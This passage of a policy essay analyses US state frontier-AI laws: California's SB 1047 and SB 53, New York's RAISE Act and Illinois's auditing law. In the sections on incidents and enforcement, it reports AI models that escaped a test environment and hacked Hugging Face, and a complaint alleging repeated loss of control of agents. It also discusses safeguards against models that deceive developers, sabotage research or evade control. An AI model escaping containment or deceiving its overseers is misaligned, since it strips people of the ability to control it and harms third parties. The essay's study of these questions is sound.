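As with the $50 million delay, the answer depends on who chooses the probability. A barge owner could draw on long experience of how often barges break loose, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A jury would also be judging the developer's estimate after a catastrophe, which could make 1 in 100,000 look careless even if it had been sensible at the time.

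Courts do not have to use the formula, and SB 1047 did not prescribe it. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, courts consider a range of factors when applying the negligence standard. A jury may simply ask whether a careful company would have released the model. That question is easier to understand, but the jury must still judge how likely the harm was.

Much of the evidence for any estimate would come from the developer's own tests. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a qualified defence of negligence, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that looks for a danger and finds one may create evidence against itself. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to assess each model before release and keep enough detail for others to repeat the tests.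 Its fourth factor also counted a rigorous investigation in the developer's favour.

### Was reasonable care a familiar standard?

Supporters presented the duty as ordinary law. Their section-by-section summary called "reasonable care" an extremely common legal standard and argued that developers could already be liable for failing to take it. On this view, the bill clarified an existing duty. Brookings added that courts had hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care, and Accountable AI's newsletter article *SB 1047* called it the "bedrock standard of negligence".

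The duty of reasonable care is an old standard and does not require certainty. It already covers AI developers, at least when carelessness leads to physical injury or property damage. Choi, who has argued for a negligence-based approach, wrote that courts could allow negligence claims over such harm without waiting for legislation.

But the bill went further than existing tort law. As Choi explains, a driver who runs a red light without hurting anyone may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence. SB 1047 would have applied its duty before training and let the attorney general seek an injunction before anyone was hurt, so it might have prevented some harms that tort law can only compensate. Negligence law also usually excludes purely financial losses, and courts may reject a claim if the link between the developer's conduct and the harm is too remote.

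Critics thought the familiar language of reasonable care would not help developers in a new field. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because it is hard to say what the standard of care is. The problem was worse for catastrophic AI risk, which had no established custom or body of court decisions, so a developer could not learn from precedent how many tests to run for biological weapons risk.

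The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, made a related objection to an earlier version of the bill. In *CalChamber-Opposed AI Regulation Bill Passes Judiciary Committee*, CalChamber (2024) called the duty to report safety incidents vague. It also argued that liability should fall on users who intend harm, because developers cannot foresee or block every misuse.

Choi's account supports much of the critics' case. He writes that reasonableness works well where a community shares norms and less well where opinions are deeply divided. Long efforts to define reasonable software development have not produced agreement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges in its AI risk framework a "current lack of consensus" on how to measure risks reliably. Courts had not filled the gap by 2026. Ramakrishnan reports that they have begun to hear the first major group of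 tort suits about foundation models, but the harms he gives as typical, such as suicides allegedly linked to chatbots, are very different from an attack on a power grid.

Supporters could point to some industry custom. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) summary of their case, most developers had already made voluntary commitments to testing and safety planning, including at the White House in 2023. These commitments are good evidence that a careful developer tests its models, but much weaker evidence of how thorough the tests should be or what result should stop a release.

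A company that did no testing, or left its model weights on an unprotected server, would have had little doubt that it was breaking the law, so critics overstated the problem when they concluded that developers could not know what would comply. The uncertainty mattered most for decisions on which careful people disagreed, such as whether to publish a powerful model's weights. Brookings accepted that a jury might find such a release careless, because people could remove the safeguards from leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

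Rejecting the bill did not remove this uncertainty. Developers still owed reasonable care under tort law, without the bill's four factors or state guidance to help clarify what that meant. They avoided the bill's penalties and paperwork, but a jury could decide after an accident that their precautions had been inadequate.

Choi suggests that developers could have more certainty if courts judged them as they usually judge doctors and lawyers, by the customs of their profession. In those fields, courts accept a minority school of practice even if most practitioners disagree with it. A similar standard for AI would let developers look to established practice, but would also give the industry much more power to decide what care means. SB 1047 made industry practice only one factor in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

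Some supporters of regulation thought reasonable care was too weak. Marcus feared that companies worth billions would defeat the standard in court after years of litigation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI supported the bill's rules but also argued for strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. A court would then not need to decide what precautions were reasonable, although it would still have to decide what caused the harm. Choi cautions that if developers do not know how to prevent harm at a sensible cost, strict liability makes them pay without encouraging better precautions.

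### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom (2024) did not cite vagueness as a reason for the veto in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He did not criticise the terms "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk", or object to courts interpreting them. He wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", but he did not claim that the bill's consequences were unclear.

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply "stringent standards" to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems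 and their capabilities were developing, and to keep pace with the technology.

Newsom was therefore criticising the bill's thresholds, the part that most resembled a rule. The bill let the agency update the number of computing operations, but not the $100 million minimum cost. Zvi expected 10^26 operations to cost less than that by 2027, after which the minimum cost would have determined which models the bill covered. Only the legislature could have extended the bill to dangerous models that cost less, by passing another law.

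Newsom's call for evidence is harder to reconcile with the bill's text. He praised the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body then developing guidance on national security risks. SB 1047 already required developers to consider that guidance and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it. Newsom may still have wanted the evidence to be gathered before the law imposed a duty of reasonable care.

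Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. After the veto, he convened a working group on frontier models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, which Wiener introduced the following year.

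## California's SB 53 and safety frameworks written by developers

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower bill by Senator Wiener, SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes it as "commonsense guardrails". SB 53 contains no general duty of reasonable care. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law's binding sections do not require it. Large developers must instead write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework.

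### Who must publish what

The law uses numerical thresholds to determine which companies it covers. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so further work on an existing model can take a company over the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers face the law's most demanding duties and the civil penalty for breaking them.

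SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
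- evade the control of its developer or user

The figures are rules, but "foreseeable" and "material" are open-ended standards. The developer is the first to interpret them, when it decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

A large developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
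- reducing the risks it finds
- reviewing those risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that its staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

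The statute does not say how well a developer must do any of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators in its official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards" and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a developer that never uses outside testers could comply by disclosing that it does not use them.

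The framework is one of four documents that the law requires.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they release a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
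| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |

A smaller developer's transparency report needs little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. They may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

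### Incidents, false statements and penalties

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Most types of critical safety incident involve actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights or a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee noted that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

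This narrowing mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did no serious damage, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, so it probably does not fit the categories that require harm. It may fit the category about deception, depending on what the models did to OpenAI's own controls and how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore lose control of models that go on to attack another company and still argue that it need not report the incident.

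The following month, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass a third party's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances", so reasonableness here is a defence for developers instead of a duty on them.

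The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks this ban, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 percent. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether releasing a model without a promised safeguard is one violation or several.

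### Whether a vaguer framework is safer for the developer

Suppose Company A's framework promises that outside experts will spend at least 200 hours attacking a model's safeguards before release. Company B promises only "the testing that we judge appropriate". Each company arranges 150 hours of such testing and releases its model. Company A has broken its framework and could owe a penalty of up to $1 million, while Company B has probably complied, although it was no more careful. Company A could avoid the problem next time by adopting Company B's wording. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days but would not need anyone's approval.

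Because the state can enforce only what a developer has written, SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to promise less.

SB 53 sets some limits on how vague a framework can be. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that does not publish a "compliant document". A page of general assurances would probably not qualify. But a court hearing such a case would decide how much detail the statute requires, not how much safety. A developer might also violate the ban on misleading statements if its vague assurances suggest that it takes more care than it does.

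A developer may still have good reasons to be specific. Company A can easily prove that it complied if it arranges 200 hours of testing, while Company B might have to show that it really judged 150 hours appropriate. SB 53 also leaves negligence law in place. After an accident, an injured person could argue that a careful developer would have set itself a minimum, although if Company A broke its promise, that would be even more useful evidence.

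Vague wording protects a developer best when it clearly leaves a decision to the developer, as Company B's does. A sentence with two possible meanings is riskier because a court may adopt the stricter one. OpenAI faced this problem within weeks of the law taking effect.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

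The framework barred OpenAI from releasing a High-rated model without safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release. OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse, including monitoring and restricted access to the model's most advanced capabilities. The dispute concerned other safeguards, meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

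The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that the framework required these safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity risk and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reported the claim and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but said The Midas Project had misread it. It said the safeguards were required only if High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the system card and believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

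OpenAI's reading has a plausible rationale, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities to deceive its developer or sabotage research. A company might sensibly reserve these safeguards for more autonomous models. The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy was weaker than this rationale. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

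OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, but it skipped the additional safeguards because its tests had not demonstrated the autonomy capability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it might have needed those safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

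Nathan Calvin did not find the framework ambiguous. He had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53. The Midas Project argued that even if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

SB 53 does not settle that argument. If OpenAI's explanation in the system card only clarified the framework, the company's duties stayed the same, but if it materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The statute does not specify who decides whether a change is material, or whether a developer is still bound by the old text until it publishes the new one.

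The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would help OpenAI with only part of a case. If OpenAI wrongly said that it had complied with its framework, it could argue that the statement was honest and reasonable. Against a claim that it failed to comply, it would need to persuade the court that its reading of the framework was correct or that it had met the stricter reading too. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is.

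California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have asked a judge to decide the dispute. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No court is known to have ruled, so OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework has prevailed in practice.

A similar disagreement followed the Hugging Face attack. Calvin and the founder of The Midas Project told Fortune (2026) in July that the models involved appeared to have reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. Calvin said the framework required OpenAI to put specific safeguards in place before developing such a model further.

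### The definitions that the legislature kept

The legislature was much less willing to let others decide which companies the law covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law replaced that power with annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027.

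The department has to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These instructions favour numerical rules over open-ended standards. The department then reports to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the definitions.

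This procedure can be slow. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, according to GovBuddy. If the department recommends a lower compute threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the change would normally apply from January 2028. But in February 2027, just after the department's first report, a developer might find a way to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The next report is not due until January 2028, and a law based on it might not apply until January 2029, almost two years after the discovery.

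Legislators could move faster by acting without a report or by passing an urgency bill, which can take effect immediately. Rulemaking by the attorney general would also have taken time. The bigger difference may be political, because a change to the definitions now needs majorities in both houses and the governor's signature, and companies that would come under the law can lobby against it at each stage. During SB 53's passage, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

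In return, elected politicians remain answerable for which companies the law covers, but they did not keep the same control over what those companies must do. The department's annual review does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident or to whether California should set minimum safety standards. Only the Office of Emergency Services has express power to make rules about developers' duties, and it may allow developers to follow a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's.

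### Evidence for later rules, or paperwork

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by lead writer Scott Singer and twelve others, defends this division of work. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, the companies with the most technical expertise design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write better laws.

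This resembles the proposal by Schuett and colleagues to start with broad principles, but SB 53 adopts more of the proposal's freedom for developers than of its close oversight. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incidents that developers report, but the statute does not authorise it to inspect a company, test a model or demand changes to a framework. The legislature dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. It protected employees who work on safety if they report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general, but an amendment removed contractors from that protection.

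The evidence may also be hard to use. The legislature found that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law lets each developer define its own thresholds, so a High rating at OpenAI may not mean the same as a similar rating at another company. The public will see only anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, and the summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law.

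Critics object that the law requires too little. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes its weaker provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer with poor safeguards could comply by describing them accurately.

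SB 53 still gives developers' frameworks legal force. The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI could now lead to a lawsuit and a penalty, whereas before 2026 the group could only have accused the company of breaking a voluntary policy. Companies also have to explain material changes to their frameworks, so they cannot quietly drop an inconvenient commitment. These benefits depend on frameworks with definite commitments and on an attorney general willing to enforce them.

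Ziosi and her co-authors accept that SB 53 should not be California's last law on the subject. They want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents. They also list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California will make as it implements the law. No state body can settle that question by binding regulation, but California could issue guidance, bring a test case or amend the statute. Members of the report's writing group have since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates, and the Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer it.

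### Implementation and enforcement at the end of 2026

The law's first full year has produced little official evidence. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on incidents, and the attorney general must publish annual reports on whistleblowers. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law and that audit requirements might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. Congress could still override SB 53, which by its terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

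CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom has also signed an executive order to speed up AI oversight in the state. The order calls for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control.

The Hugging Face attack led to the most serious enforcement action, a subpoena that Bonta served on OpenAI in the autumn. He said at the time that developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models did not carry out cyberattacks (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). That responsibility goes further than SB 53, which requires a developer to describe and follow its own approach to such risks.

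California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment, misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The last allegation is close to what he would have to prove under SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's framework.

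The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. Because incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported any of them to the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

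Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and court orders for better monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He would need to prove 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The orders may matter more to him than the money, because SB 53's enforcement section provides only for financial penalties. SB 53 also lets OpenAI choose its own safeguards for testing, but in this case a San Francisco judge could find them inadequate and order better ones.

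## New York's RAISE Act and an office that can write rules

California gave no agency a general power to make rules for frontier developers. New York has created an office with that power, but it first removed the duties that most needed explaining.

The New York Senate passed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Like SB 1047, that version banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It gave no agency the power to explain the phrase. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 drops the ban and gives an office the power to write rules.

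### How the ban disappeared

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it was vague, an objection Governor Newsom had not raised when he vetoed SB 1047. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53.

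The Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repealed and replaced the June text. The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed in June, with the replacement that the Senate published in 2026.

| Subject | June 2025 text | Amended act | Result |
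|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Banned if it "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No limit based on risk | Removed |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Describe safeguards in a framework and follow it | Replaced by disclosure |
| Safety plan | "Reasonable" protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten topics | Replaced by disclosure |
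| Tests | Keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | Replaced by disclosure |
| Statements | None that are knowingly false or materially misleading | None that are materially false or misleading, unless reasonable and in good faith | Kept, with a new defence |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Kept, for fewer kinds of incident |
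| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Reduced |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the deployment ban under "strict liability". The label fits in that the ban, like SB 1047's, did not depend on how careful the developer was. But a judge would first have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, and the June text listed no factors for deciding. Hochul's complaint about specificity was therefore fair. The legislature could have answered it by adding factors or letting an agency define the terms, but it deleted the ban, even though it also created an agency.

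The amendment also broadened the act's definition of harm. The June text counted harm by a malicious user only if the user's conduct was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the amended act drops both conditions. The amended act also lowers the minimum number of deaths or serious injuries from 100 to 51. Developers now have more risks to describe, but they have no general duty to keep any of them at a reasonable level.

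The amended act narrowed the definition of an incident by copying California's categories. The June text had covered a model that acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if the episode was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face might well have qualified. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it may not apply to such an attack under the new definition.

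### What the office may decide

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, belongs to the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Its rulemaking clause authorises rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as more information after an incident or a duty to send frameworks to the office. A separate clause allows the office to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to New York's.

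This rulemaking authority, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls "broad", is broad over information, but the clause does not mention safeguards, testing methods or deployment. The statute fixes the compute threshold, the $500 million revenue threshold and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The office can only recommend changes on those subjects, in an annual report to the governor and legislative leaders that starts in January 2028.

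The office decides some smaller questions that California left to developers. Both laws require a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule". California lets the developer set that alternative schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement and payment, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is the only deployment ban left in the act, and it applies regardless of the model's risk. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, after notice and a hearing. Only the attorney general can seek the act's penalties for more serious violations. Attorney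 General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The act divides the office's costs among large developers in "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether they depend on revenue, number of models or something else. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If five developers split that sum equally, each would pay $2.08 million, about twice the maximum penalty for a first violation.

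The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review developers' frameworks. The department has also issued guidance that makes the quarterly summaries due within 30 days of each quarter's end, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office does not appear to have proposed any regulation under the act yet.

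### The smoking ban that went too far

A New York agency may fill in the details of a statute but may not make the basic policy choices. The leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). A statute let the state's Public Health Council regulate almost anything that affected public health. In 1987 the council used this power to restrict smoking in many indoor public places. It exempted bars and small restaurants, among others, and offered waivers to businesses that would suffer financially. The legislature had restricted smoking in a few kinds of places in 1975, but about 40 later bills to extend the restrictions had failed.

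The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, struck down the regulations and left the statute in force. Four circumstances together persuaded it that the council had made policy:

- The council had weighed health against economic and social interests, as its exemptions showed, without direction from the legislature.
- It had written a comprehensive code on a clean slate, with no legislative policy whose details it could fill in.
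- The legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject, amid public debate and heavy lobbying.
- The council had not needed any special expertise in health to write the regulations.

The court has since described these factors as guidelines, so an agency does not have to win on all four. In 2014 it used them to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

In *Garcia v. New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene* (2018), some parents challenged a rule by the city's Board of Health that required yearly flu vaccination for young children in the childcare and preschool programmes it regulated. The court upheld the rule. The board had specific legislative authority over vaccination, had long used it, and had relied on its expertise in public health. In *Boreali*, by contrast, a general power over public health was not enough to support a choice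 the legislature had never made.

### An incident form and a risk limit

Suppose DIGIT adopts a rule requiring every incident report to follow a standard form, with a timeline of events and a list of the safeguards that failed. The act already requires a reporting system that records the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Asking for a timeline and a list of failed safeguards falls within the office's power over reporting. The office would be filling in the details of a policy the legislature chose, and deciding which technical facts are useful takes some expertise. A developer could still argue that a particular question was irrational or too burdensome, but it would have little chance of getting the whole form struck down under *Boreali*.

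Suppose the office forbids the deployment of any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing over 50 people. Estimating that chance would require technical expertise, which would help the office on the fourth factor. But choosing 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million requires weighing lives against the benefits of a new model and the losses from delaying it, and the act contains no instruction on how to do so.

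The legislative history would hurt the office's case even more. In *Boreali*, the legislature had failed to agree on a broader smoking ban. With New York's frontier AI law, the legislature passed a ban on unreasonable risk and then repealed it, so a judge would probably see the office's rule as an attempt to restore what the legislature had removed.

The penalty clause supports the same conclusion. It covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework, but not deploying a model that is too risky. A court might therefore reject the rule because the statute doesn't authorise it, without considering *Boreali*. The office could reply that the rule "implements" the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". But that finding, like the one in California's law, imposes no duty.

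The incident form is much less vulnerable to a legal challenge. Spangler reported that Hochul said the state could require a "kill switch". By the same reasoning, she would probably need a new statute for that, because a duty to build one would concern developers' conduct.

A rule about "in detail" would be a closer case. It could matter more than either of the imagined rules, because New York's act, like SB 53, gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. DIGIT could require each framework to state which test results would stop a release. That rule would probably survive a legal challenge, because developers would still choose the results and the rule would only concern what they publish. If DIGIT also chose the results, it would in effect be setting a risk limit.

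### What rulemaking adds

Under New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days. It must explain its legal authority, the likely costs and the alternatives it considered. When it adopts the rule, it has to respond to the main issues commenters raised. Anyone with a legally recognised injury from the final rule can then ask a court to annul it, usually within four months.

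Case-by-case enforcement gives people much less opportunity to object. If James accused a developer of publishing a framework without enough detail, only that developer could contest her reading of "in detail", whereas anyone can object to a proposed rule while the office can still change it.

The department's recent work on "buy now, pay later" loans is an example of this process. The legislature passed a law on these loans in May 2025, and the department released an informal draft of the rules in February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Teases Extensive New BNPL Requirements In Pre-Proposal Rulemaking Activity* (2026). The formal proposal of July 2026 made several changes, such as excluding mortgages, according to Mondaq's *NY DFS Unveils Proposed BNPL Regulations* (2026). Lenders could see the department's thinking change before any rules bound them. But comments closed on 14 September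 and the rules take effect 180 days after adoption, so they could not apply before March 2027, 22 months after the law passed.

A rule on frontier AI might not need the 180-day wait, but the office would still have to allow at least two months for comments unless it used its emergency powers. Even an open process may favour companies, since the few developers the act covers can afford detailed comments and lawsuits. A member of the public who wants a stricter rule may find it hard to show the kind of personal harm that a court requires.

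The office can avoid much of this procedure by issuing guidance, which state law exempts from rulemaking if it only explains existing requirements and has no legal effect. Guidance about a filing date is harmless. But if the office used guidance to specify how much detail a framework needs, developers would probably comply to avoid trouble with the attorney general, even though nobody would have had a right to comment on the draft.

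## Outside auditors in Illinois and California

New York gave a public office some power to explain its frontier AI law. Illinois instead requires developers to hire private auditors, and no public body tells those auditors what to look for. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

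California followed in September 2026 with two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315 copies most of California's SB 53, including the compute and revenue thresholds and the ten topics that a developer's framework must describe. It also requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their "compliance with the requirements of this Section", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. That section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Other sections deal with incident reports and whistleblowers, so the audit does not have to cover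 those duties.

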